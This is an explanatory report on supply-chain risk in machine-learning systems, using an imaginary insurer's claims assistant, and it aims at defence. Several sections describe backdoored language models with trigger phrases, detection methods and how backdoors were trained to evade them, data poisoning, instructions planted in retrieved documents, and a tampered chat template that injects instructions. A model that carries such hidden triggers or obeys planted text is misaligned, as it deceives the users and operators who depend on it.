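# Third-party exposure in machine-learning stacks: libraries, datasets, hosted models and APIs

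## What a model stack is made of and where outsiders can reach it

A machine-learning system is software that learns part of its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its model stack consists of the training data, the programs that learn from that data, the resulting trained model, and the programs and machines used to run the model. Hardly any organisation makes its whole stack. Teams download libraries, datasets and trained models published by others, and they rent models that run on another company's machines. Any part that someone outside the organisation makes, hosts or can change is a third-party component. A supply-chain attack corrupts such a component at its source and can reach everyone who uses it.

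Suppliers provide AI systems with training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services, according to guidance the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released with agencies from seven other countries. Any of these may contain a weakness that an attacker can use.

### One assistant, from training data to answer

This section uses the example of an imaginary insurer's assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims, such as whether the policy covers a cracked windscreen, which documents are still missing and when the money will arrive. Companies already run similar systems. OpenAI (2026) describes one at the US insurer Travelers, which takes car-damage claims by voice, uses OpenAI's models and connects to the insurer's own claims systems. The imaginary assistant does more of the work in-house, so the example covers more kinds of outside parts. An insurer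 that rented nearly everything, or trained more itself, would face a different mix of risks.

The team starts with the insurer's data, which is years of past questions with its staff's answers, and adds a public set of question-and-answer pairs for variety. People mark the good answers in a labelling tool such as Label Studio. The public dataset and the tool both come from outside. A dataset can also change after the team has chosen it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an external source may alter its content or format without any version change in the system that draws on it.

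Next, the team downloads a language model, because training one from scratch costs far more than an insurer would spend. The download is mainly the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. Teams usually find one on a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The largest, the Hugging Face Hub, holds over 3 million models and 1 million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. The download usually also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model reads, and sometimes a script that runs when the model loads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts the tokenizer and script, along with the weights, as ways in for an attacker.

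The downloaded model is not specialised for insurance claims, so a contractor fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The contractor returns an adapter, a small file of additional weights that works only with the exact base model it came from. The insurer keeps its policy wordings in documents outside the weights. A second downloaded model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a search library such as FAISS finds the passages closest to a customer's question. The assistant then uses those passages to answer.

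To serve answers, the team installs vLLM, an inference server, which is a program that loads the weights and responds to requests. vLLM is a dependency, a software package that other software needs, and it is a direct dependency because the team chose it. vLLM needs PyTorch, the library that does the arithmetic, and PyTorch needs packages of its own. PyTorch and those packages are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. The team runs all of this software in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs, and builds the container on a ready-made image from the chip maker NVIDIA. After NVIDIA updates the image, any container the team rebuilds on it changes too.

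The assistant passes questions that are too hard for the insurer's model to a larger model at an outside provider. It does so through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Training or running models on a provider's machines is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). A gateway library between the assistant and the provider holds the provider's access keys and sends each request to the right place.

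The answer finally reaches the customer's phone through the insurer's own API, which makes the insurer a provider too. If the insurer keeps the conversations and trains the next version on them, its customers also become suppliers of data.

### Five kinds of exposure

The assistant's attack surface is every point at which an outsider can put something into it or get something out. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term similarly, as the points along a system's edge where an attacker could try to get in, interfere with it or take data out. Some of these points open months before the first customer arrives, when someone on the team installs a package or downloads a model, and others stay open for as long as the service runs. The points fall into five kinds of exposure, and a defence against one usually does little against the rest.

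Outside code runs on the insurer's machines, where a package can do anything the account running it may do, including reading files and sending them elsewhere. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that in March 2026 two malicious releases of that gateway library were on Python's public package index for about 40 minutes. They contained code built to collect cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and could also reach projects that used LiteLLM only through another package. Legitimate code can also expose a system if the team sets it up carelessly. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of an inference server without a password, which lets a stranger use its expensive hardware and steal or tamper with the models.

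Anyone who can write some of a model's training examples can influence what it learns, and doing this with bad intent is called data poisoning. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Carlini and colleagues which showed that poisoning a web-scale dataset was practical for $60. Outsiders can also reach the model through documents that the assistant looks up while answering, since the model may treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction.

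Downloaded weights can contain behaviour that nobody can see in the file. The worst case is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one, but to agree with the user when the question opens with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Someone who did not know the phrase could test such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong.

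A hosted model creates a different kind of dependence, because the provider sees the questions and can change the answers. Questions about claims contain names, addresses and injuries. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should find out which vendors can access their data, what those vendors do with it and whether it goes abroad. The answers can also change without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made its Claude models answer worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to the wrong type of server.

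Finally, the insurer's own users can copy its model through its API. If they collect enough questions and answers, they can train another model on them. This is a common technique called distillation, and it also works without the owner's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

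Most parts of the claims assistant carry more than one of these exposures, or bring a further problem of their own:

| Part of the assistant | Main exposure | What else can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Public question-and-answer dataset | Outsiders' examples shape the model | Some dataset files can run code when a program opens them |
| Downloaded model and the contractor's adapter | Hidden behaviour in the weights | A loading script can run as ordinary code |
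| vLLM, PyTorch and the packages they bring in | Outside code runs on the insurer's machines | A badly configured server lets strangers in |
| Gateway library | Outside code runs on the insurer's machines | It handles every outgoing question and holds the provider's keys |
| Hosted model | The provider sees questions and can change answers | The provider can retire the model |
| The insurer's own API | Users can copy the model | Users' questions may end up in the next round of training |

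### Written parts and trained parts

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the contents of a stack into two groups. People, or programs they control, write the first group, which includes scripts, container images, prompt templates and server settings. These parts consist of explicit instructions, so a reviewer can work out their behaviour by reading them. The second group comes from training and includes model weights, adapters and every model derived from another. Their behaviour depends on numbers shaped by data and chance, and nobody can infer it from inspection alone.

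Suppose somebody wanted the claims assistant to give out a false bank account number whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. They could write this into the prompt template, the text file containing the assistant's instructions, or train it into the model's weights. Anyone who opened the template could read the added instruction, but anyone who opened the weights file would see only a long list of numbers, much like the list in an unaltered model.

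A hash does not remove this difference. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does, so the insurer can use it to confirm that the weights on its disk are the ones the publisher released. The hash does not show whether those weights were any good. A reviewer can judge a script by reading it, but this does not work for weights. Rebuilding the weights file and comparing the two versions does not work either, because a second training run produces different numbers.

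The research agency of the US intelligence community ran a programme on hidden backdoors in models from 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that statistical checks on weights work best on smaller models when clean ones are available for comparison, and work significantly less well on large models.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026), Bulut planted a backdoor in a language model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A trigger phrase made the model write code that contacts the wrong web host. A script condensed the change in the weights into one page, and a large language model that read the page flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When the backdoor came in an adapter, the format that the insurer's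 contractor delivers, it flagged 0 of 48. Comparing the models' outputs on six sample tasks identified 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. That comparison did not need the trigger, but the sample tasks closely resembled the ones that the backdoor affected, and a buyer cannot count on having such similar tasks.

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted base and a few clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. Khilar then trained eight more models to evade the method. The method failed on all eight, while their backdoors still worked every time. A positive finding is therefore valuable, since an auditor can try out the suspected phrase, but a clean result does little to rule out a backdoor planted by an attacker who knows the check exists.

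### How much there is to read

People can read the written parts of a stack, but whether anyone will depends on how much there is to read. Cesarano and Monperrus set out to measure that amount. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, such as coordinating training runs or storing documents for search, and used a language model to help collect candidate open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. They also checked that every job had at least one project to fill it. This produced a reference stack of 48 projects, each fixed at a released version.

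Those 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, about 392 million in total, excluding comments and blank lines. So each line in the chosen projects comes with nearly four more that nobody chose. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to the shared layer of container, deployment and monitoring software underneath everything else. An attack on that layer can reach data, training and serving at once without touching anything specific to machine learning.

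No single product uses all 48 projects, so no real system contains all 392 million lines. The claims assistant would need only a fraction of them. The count is also incomplete, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ projects, and their map of the stack omits links that arise only while a program runs, such as its reliance on the graphics-chip driver. The count does not measure flaws, either. But even a small fraction of the total is more code than an insurer's team could review by hand, and most of it would be code the team never chose.

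Models also spread through other people's software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database lists as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories, and a further 419 models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones. One sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 repositories, five of which ship ready-made containers with the model inside. A model's name in the code does not prove that the flagged file was ever loaded or that it was flagged correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also identified recurring ways developers use these models, and found no sign in any of them of a check on where the model came from.

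## Choosing what to build and what to take from others

An insurer planning the claims assistant could write nearly all of it, rent nearly all of it, or combine the two. The choice determines which third parties the insurer has to trust, how much maintenance it takes on and what it has to protect. Four options cover most of the range.

In a full in-house build, the insurer writes its own training and serving programs and trains a model only on its own records. It can also train in-house but rely on public frameworks such as PyTorch and on public text. A third option is to download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and self-host it, which means running it on machines the insurer controls. Or the insurer can send every question to a hosted model through an API and never hold any weights.

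| Option | Who can run code on the insurer's machines | Who can alter the model | Who sees the insurer's data | Who must patch | What there is to steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, data and training | Its staff, and the makers of the operating system and chip drivers | Its staff, and anyone who writes or labels its records | Its staff | The insurer writes and installs every fix to its own code | Original weights, private training data and the code |
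| Own training on public frameworks and data | Its staff, system makers and the maintainers of every package | Its staff, contributors to the public data and anyone who tampers with the frameworks | Its staff | Maintainers write fixes and the insurer installs them | Original weights and private training data |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned and self-hosted | Its staff, system makers, package maintainers and, if a script comes with the weights, the model's publisher | The publisher before the download; the contractor and the insurer's staff after it | Its staff and the fine-tuning contractor | Maintainers fix the software and the insurer installs the fixes; faulty weights need retraining or a new release | The fine-tuned weights or adapter, and the private examples behind them |
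| Hosted model called through an API | Its staff, system makers and the maintainers of the gateway and its packages | The provider, at any time | Its staff, the provider and perhaps the provider's subcontractors | The provider patches the model's servers and the insurer patches its own side | Access keys, prompts and stored conversations |

The data column lists only those who have permission to read the records. Whichever option the insurer picked, a malicious package on its machines could read the same records without permission. The table is also for an insurer that owns its machines. If it rents them, it also has to trust the cloud company.

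*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which advises governments on this choice, describes an intermediate option in which vendors sell a customer a dedicated copy of a model. The version stays fixed until the customer wants a new one, and the data can stay inside a cloud area that the customer has approved. A dedicated copy can cost more than an ordinary API if the customer sends few queries.

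The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that they rely heavily on outside providers for finished products or pre-trained models to build on. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), insurers tend to buy standard products for general office work and develop their own applications around another company's model for core processes. About 38% of respondents let the model look things up in their documents, 21% fine-tune it, and 27% do neither.

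Cost explains much of this. Lu and colleagues put the final training run of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at about $5.6 million. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that computing for a whole project, including experiments, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. On that estimate, DeepSeek's computing would have cost between about $7 million and $22 million, excluding salaries.

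Adapting a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Switzerland trained its public 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, from scratch in about 6 million chip-hours. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours. It also adapted a 9-billion-parameter model on eight chips in what works out to a week.

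The SEA-LION team at first trained its models from scratch, mainly to learn how, and secondarily because it worried about sending sensitive data to public APIs. The licences of the open models then available were also too restrictive, and LLaMA-1's barred commercial use. By the second version of SEA-LION, models with looser licences existed, and a team limited to legally usable data could no longer train a model to match the leading ones, so the team switched to adapting other people's models.

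### The argument for building from scratch

A security-minded manager might still say that the money would be well spent, because a system without outsiders in it is safer. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Every outside supplier gives attackers another way in.
2. An organisation that builds from scratch has no outside suppliers.
3. The code it writes is at least as secure as the code it would have borrowed.
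4. Building creates nothing new for attackers to go after.

Suppliers do give attackers ways in. Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) argues that AI makes flaws easier both to find and to plant. It predicts that AI tools for auditing code will also improve but that some attacks will still get past them, so it recommends simpler software with fewer unnecessary dependencies. This is sound advice, because a package the insurer never installs cannot bring malicious code onto its machines, however skilled attackers become.

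Removing every supplier is much harder. Only a small number of organisations train base models, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, and even those use other companies' components. Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, both listed by Lu and colleagues, use tiktoken, a tokenizer library from their competitor OpenAI. Apertus needed 4,096 NVIDIA chips, which require NVIDIA's drivers. A team that wrote its own tokenizer and training code would still run them on somebody else's operating system.

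Training data usually comes from outside too. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. If the insurer had a million claims files of 1,000 tokens each, it would have one billion tokens, or one fifteen-thousandth as much. That might be enough for a small model that sorts letters by type, which the insurer could realistically build entirely in-house. A model that can discuss a cracked windscreen with a customer needs far more text than an insurer owns. Other people wrote most of that text, as well as many of the letters in the insurer's own files.

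In-house code also lacks outside scrutiny. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, its maintainers can publish a fix along with an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw. Nobody will publish an advisory for a program that only one insurer runs, so the insurer's team has to find the flaw before attackers do or learn about it from an attack.

NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), draft guidance on secure software development, recommends that developers reuse well-secured software where they can instead of duplicating what it does, partly because this lowers the risk of new vulnerabilities. It describes reuse as particularly important for security functions such as encryption. It recommends in-house components only for needs that third-party ones cannot meet better.

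Private code still has some security advantages. The same NIST draft says that keeping code from the public may make its flaws harder or slower for attackers to find. Someone who plants malicious code in a popular package may also reach thousands of companies at once, which isn't possible through a program with only one user. Private code helps less against an attacker who has targeted this particular insurer, because secrecy only delays the search for flaws, and no outsider has had a chance to report them.

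Whether to build something or use a package depends largely on how much the team would be replacing. The blogger Glen Rhodes discusses AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that a language model write simple functions directly, so that a project needs no package for them. Rhodes agrees about small utilities, where a team can copy the logic and own it, but thinks a team probably does need something as complex as LiteLLM. Generating code only works if someone reads it, because otherwise the team has replaced a package that other people have at least looked at with code that nobody has checked.

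The last premise, that building creates nothing new to attack, is the weakest of the four. An insurer that trains or fine-tunes a model acquires weights that it could lose, and it would not hold them if it only rented a model. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, calls the weights of a self-hosted model highly sensitive and expects firms to store them securely.

Copying through the API, known as model extraction, also becomes a bigger worry the more the insurer builds. If the assistant only passes questions to a hosted model, a rival could rent the same model and would gain little by copying the assistant. If the insurer has fine-tuned an open-weight model, anyone can download the base model for free, so only the added expertise in claims is worth copying. If the insurer has trained its own model and it handles claims better than anything on sale, the whole model is worth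 copying.

Selling access to a model increases the risk that someone will copy it. Lu and colleagues point out that a government with its own model can recover some of the cost by charging businesses to use it. An insurer could do the same with other insurers, but every paying customer could then train an imitation on the model's answers. The builder can avoid most of this risk by keeping the model for its own staff.

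So the argument supports only a much narrower conclusion. The insurer gets safer by removing packages it does not need. Writing its own replacements helps only where its team can maintain them as well as the original maintainers did. If it trains a language model from scratch, it no longer has to trust the publisher of the weights, but it still has to trust the many strangers who wrote the training text.

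A system built in-house also has to work. New York City spent more than $600,000 developing its own chatbot for legal questions and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice. Lu and colleagues conclude that in such cases a reliable commercial model, answering from a controlled set of documents, may be the safer choice.

### How the number of suppliers changes the odds

A short calculation shows why the number of packages matters. Suppose that attackers have a probability *p* of compromising any given supplier within a year, and that what happens to one supplier has no bearing on the others. One supplier gets through the year unharmed with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* suppliers get through with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that attackers compromise at least one of them is whatever remains:

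1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a given package is compromised in a year, were an illustrative 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 0.1% with 100 packages. With 11,508 packages, the number Cesarano and Monperrus counted as dependencies of the 48 projects they studied, it would be about 10.9%, even though each package is no riskier.

| Yearly chance for each package | With 100 packages | With 11,508 packages |
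|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 68.4% |

The result for the larger stack ranges from about one in ninety to two in three, depending on a number that nobody knows well, so the formula is better for comparing two designs than for prediction. The formula also counts compromises at suppliers, which are more frequent than harm to the insurer, because the insurer is harmed only if it installs the bad release before someone withdraws it.

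By the formula's rough estimate, removing one package from the larger stack lowers the chance by about a thousandth of a percentage point, and removing a thousand lowers it from 10.9% to 10.0%. Replacing a package by copying one small function into the insurer's own code therefore lowers the chance very little, unless that package also brought in hundreds of others.

Real suppliers are not independent, however, because they share maintainers, build services and security tools. A break-in at one can give an attacker the credentials to break into another. The programmer Simon Willison traces the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 to an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated builds. That attack probably gave the attackers the credentials they needed to publish the releases.

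Links of this kind make compromises rarer but bigger, if *p* stays the same. Suppose the 11,508 packages fall into groups of 100, each with one shared publishing system, and that anyone who breaks into a system gets the whole group. Suppose also that each system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a break-in, so that each package has the same risk as before. The chance of a break-in to any of the roughly 115 systems is then about 0.12%, but each break-in compromises a hundred packages at once. Averaged over many years, the number of compromised packages is the same with or without the shared systems.

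However the packages are linked, the chance of at least one compromise cannot exceed *n* times *p*, which here is 11.5%. The 10.9% from the simple formula is therefore close to the worst case if *p* is right. But *p* may well be wrong. If it is based on each package's own record, it would miss break-ins that begin at a shared tool. Attackers also don't pick targets at random, and a gateway library that holds access keys is more attractive to them than a library that formats dates.

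A hosted model replaces much of this long list with one company. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of seriously compromising the provider in a year, including through the provider's own packages, that is a hundred times the risk of a single package. It is still far below 10.9%, even after adding the risk from the few packages that the insurer still installs.

A breach at the provider could cause a much larger loss, though. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that AI systems gather large amounts of often personal data, which attracts attackers and raises the damage when they succeed. It also lists sharing resources with a provider's other customers as a source of vulnerabilities. On the illustrative figures, the two risks have the same expected cost if a breach at the provider costs the insurer about 109 times as much as a bad package. That is quite possible, because a bad package that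 reaches only a test machine may take a few days' work to fix, whereas a provider may hold years of records of customers' addresses and injuries.

Many insurers would also suffer on the same day. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 88% of the market for language models that businesses use through APIs.

Lu and colleagues recommend spreading the risk over several suppliers. A second provider protects the insurer well against outages, but it raises the risk of a leak if both providers receive customer data. Suppose each provider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, independently of the other. The chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. But if the insurer sends its customers' questions to both, the chance that at least one leaks them roughly doubles, to 2 in 1,000.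 A standby provider that receives no customer data until the first one fails avoids most of that extra risk.

### What official guidance advises

Government agencies have mostly declined to say whether organisations should build or buy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the writing of *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it published in November 2023 with the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) and agencies from 16 other countries. Under the guidelines, organisations should consider supply-chain security when they choose between in-house and external components. The choice between training a new model, using an existing one and calling one through an API should be "appropriate to your requirements", a criterion that excludes few options.

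The guidelines' conditions for each route are more useful. An organisation that works with an outside model provider should examine that provider's security. One that downloads weights should scan them and open them in isolation, as it would any untrusted code. One that calls an API should control what it sends, for example by making users log in and confirm before they submit something sensitive. Organisations should also have an alternative ready for any critical system.

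In the guidelines, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want suppliers to take much of the responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because people who use an outside component usually cannot see enough of it to judge its risks. That is a reasonable aim, but an insurer cannot rely on it unless the contract requires it. The UK's technology department, DSIT, has since built on the guidelines in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Between 83% and 90% of respondents to a 2024 consultation supported each of the code's principles.

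The Australian-led guidance on AI supply chains is newer and more specific. It covers everything from full outsourcing to in-house development without preferring either. The first edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), published in October, warned that open-source models and datasets from public websites can make supply-chain risks "more pronounced". The March 2026 revision calls pre-trained models and third-party datasets beneficial, but warns that they can already be compromised. This better fits the situation of an insurer that cannot realistically train its own language model and has to decide which one to trust.

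The revision also tells organisations to quarantine and test outside data before it enters their systems. For services, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests contract terms that restrict training on the customer's data, grant a right to audit, set continuity requirements and state who is responsible for what. It also lists questions for suppliers, such as how they verify that a saved model is sound and how they know that nobody has tampered with the training data. An insurer that builds in-house should answer the same questions, because if it cannot, it has little reason to think its own model safer than a supplier's.

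NIST is preparing more detailed US advice in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026. In its outline, NIST (2026) plans different scenarios for models on an organisation's own premises and models that a third party hosts. As of October 2026, the project's page listed that outline and a concept paper but no finished overlay.

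### Questions for making the choice

The insurer can decide separately for each part of the assistant, writing one, downloading another and renting a third. For each part, it helps to ask the following questions in order, because an early answer can rule out an option before anyone spends time on the later questions.

1. Does this part need a trained model? The 2023 guidelines ask organisations to be confident that AI suits the task. Finding out which documents are missing from a claim takes a database query, and the insurer can write that itself.

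2. What happens if this part leaks data, gives a wrong answer or stops working? A part that can pay out money needs stricter answers to all the later questions than one that drafts a greeting.

3. May the data leave the organisation? If it may not, an ordinary hosted API is out, unless the insurer can strip names and injuries from the questions first. A dedicated copy of a vendor's model may still be acceptable if it runs inside an approved cloud area.

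4. Does the model have to behave next month as it did in testing? If an unannounced change by a provider would be dangerous, the insurer needs weights that it holds itself or a contract that fixes the version.

5. Does something that already exists do the job well enough? If so, the insurer should normally use it, after checking it for this particular purpose. NIST advises repeating the check if the component later takes on a substantially different job. If the function is small and has nothing to do with security, writing it is often better.

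6. Who will look after it? A self-hosted model needs someone to secure the server, control access and install urgent fixes. A lack of skilled staff was among the main hurdles that insurers reported to EIOPA. An insurer with nobody available on a Saturday night may well be safer with a hosted model, even though the provider then sees its questions.

7. Who will be able to query the finished system, and what would they gain by copying it? A distinctive model that stays with the insurer's own claims handlers needs less protection against copying than one that every customer, or every rival, can question all day.

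8. What would make the insurer change its mind, and could it act on that? Lu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what should reopen the choice, such as a vendor's new prices or policies, a big improvement in open models or a new regulation. The insurer should also try out the switch to its alternative once, before it has to make it in a hurry.

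## Recording and verifying what comes in

Once the insurer decides to download a model, it needs to know exactly what it has received and whether that is what it meant to get. A team would normally set up four tools to help with this, in the following order: a bill of materials, a lock file of hashes, signature checks and build attestations. Each has a narrow purpose, and a model with a backdoor can pass all four.

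This section's example is Answer-8B, an imaginary open-weight model that an imaginary publisher, Fernhill, offers on Hugging Face as Fernhill/Answer-8B. The download contains the weights, a tokenizer, a configuration file and a chat template, which converts a conversation into the model's input format.

### The bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components, and the components inside those, with their versions, makers and origins. It is most useful when someone announces a flaw in a package, because a team can search the list in minutes instead of inspecting every server.

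Models and datasets need extra fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set in May, including fields for models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures. For Answer-8B, the insurer would record the producer, the exact version, a hash of the weights, the licence and any earlier model Fernhill started from. It would also want the source and hash of each training dataset. If Fernhill has disclosed only "public web text", the insurer should write "unknown" for the hash, so that nobody mistakes the gap for an oversight.

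A bill of materials does not prove its own accuracy, because its author may have missed a component or copied a false claim from the publisher's page. The G7 group says the list is not enough by itself and must be connected to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Publishers also disclose too little to fill such a list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and the best scored 69. About 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named any dataset. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the generator, since nearly every model got the same 40% in one category, which publishers' habits can't easily explain. Because the study generated the lists itself, it does not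 show how many publishers provide one.

Few rules required such lists for AI in 2026. The G7 fields are voluntary, as are those in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners published that document in July, adding component hashes and the list author's signature. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers of products with digital elements to produce an ordinary SBOM. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, also points to parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. For now, most buyers who want a list for an AI system have to require it in the contract, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require one.

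### Names that change hands

The entry "Fernhill/Answer-8B" identifies the model only by account and title, and someone else can later take over both. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old title, and every program that requested the model by name would receive the new one.

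If Fernhill closed its account, users might get some warning, because their downloads would fail until a stranger took over the name. A takeover is harder to notice if another company buys Fernhill and moves the models to its own account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the buyer deletes the old Fernhill account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's upload takes priority over the redirect. The insurer's downloads never fail, so nobody has a reason to check them.

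Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud platforms. Among the Hugging Face models that Google's Vertex AI offered for deployment, they found several whose author accounts no longer existed, and they registered one of the abandoned names. Their replacement model contained code that opened a connection back to their own machine. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment. They also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scan does not protect.

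The insurer can avoid this by requesting an exact revision. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and Git assigns every saved state a long identifier calculated from its contents and history. SC Media explains that developers can pass this identifier to the loading function in its "revision" setting. A stranger's repository would not contain that revision, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. A label such as "main" doesn't protect against this, because whoever controls the repository can move it to new files. The insurer should also keep its own copy, since it can't download a pinned revision after the publisher has deleted it.

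### Hashes in a lock file

A lock file records the exact version of every package a system uses, including indirect dependencies, and can record a hash of each file. When someone installs the system again, the installer hashes what it downloads and stops if a hash doesn't match. The insurer can do the same for Answer-8B by recording the model's revision and a hash of each downloaded file, then checking those hashes whenever it copies the model to a new server.

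A match shows that the file is the one the insurer recorded. The check catches a damaged download, an unannounced replacement on the hub and tampering on the insurer's own storage. But if Fernhill's weights already contained a backdoor on the first day, the backdoored file will still match the lock file.

If the insurer copies the first hash from the page that offers the file, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. The Australian guidance therefore recommends a registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, with fresh tests for each new version. The lock file can then point to the registry, so servers never need to fetch a model from the public hub.

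### Signatures

A signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The signing software computes a short hash of the content and signs the hash, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. With the older method, the publisher holds a secret key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign as the publisher. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids the long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where the publisher can watch for signatures it didn't make.

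The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has adapted this to models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool, built by people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, that handles models of any format or size. To check Answer-8B, the insurer gives the tool the files, the signature, the signer's expected identity and the service that should have confirmed that identity, following the procedure in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The expected identity is essential because a stranger who took over the Fernhill name could produce a valid signature from their own account, and a check that accepted any valid signature would let it through.

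A successful check shows that someone in control of Fernhill's signing account approved these files and that nobody has altered them since. But an attacker who has broken into the account can also sign files, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. The signature also does not show how the file reached the buyer. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a signed file uploaded to two sites has identical signatures on both, so the buyer cannot tell which site supplied it.

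The signature also has to cover every file in the download. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that publishers often leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. Fernhill's weights could pass every check while an altered chat template adds an instruction to each conversation. Signing the full release and verifying the signature when the model runs would prevent this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely sign every file.

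Adoption of model signing is uneven among both publishers and operators. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up the signature check themselves when a server downloads a model. Red Hat sells a product that can run the check before a model server starts, if the operator has marked that server for it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that publishers on Hugging Face rarely signed information about a model's origin.

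Supporters of model signing want hubs to make it the default. Publishers already log in to upload, so a hub could create the signature in the same step, check it and display the result. Sceptics object that the tools are still changing and that signing enormous files takes too much work. The second objection is weak because nearly all the work is computing the hashes, which a careful buyer needs for its lock file anyway.

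### Build attestations

An attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what source someone built a file. SLSA, a widely used framework for such statements, has fields for the identity of the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For a package such as vLLM, the insurer could use the attestation to check that the project's official build service made the file from the project's public source code. An attacker who had stolen only the password for uploading packages could not easily fake this attestation.

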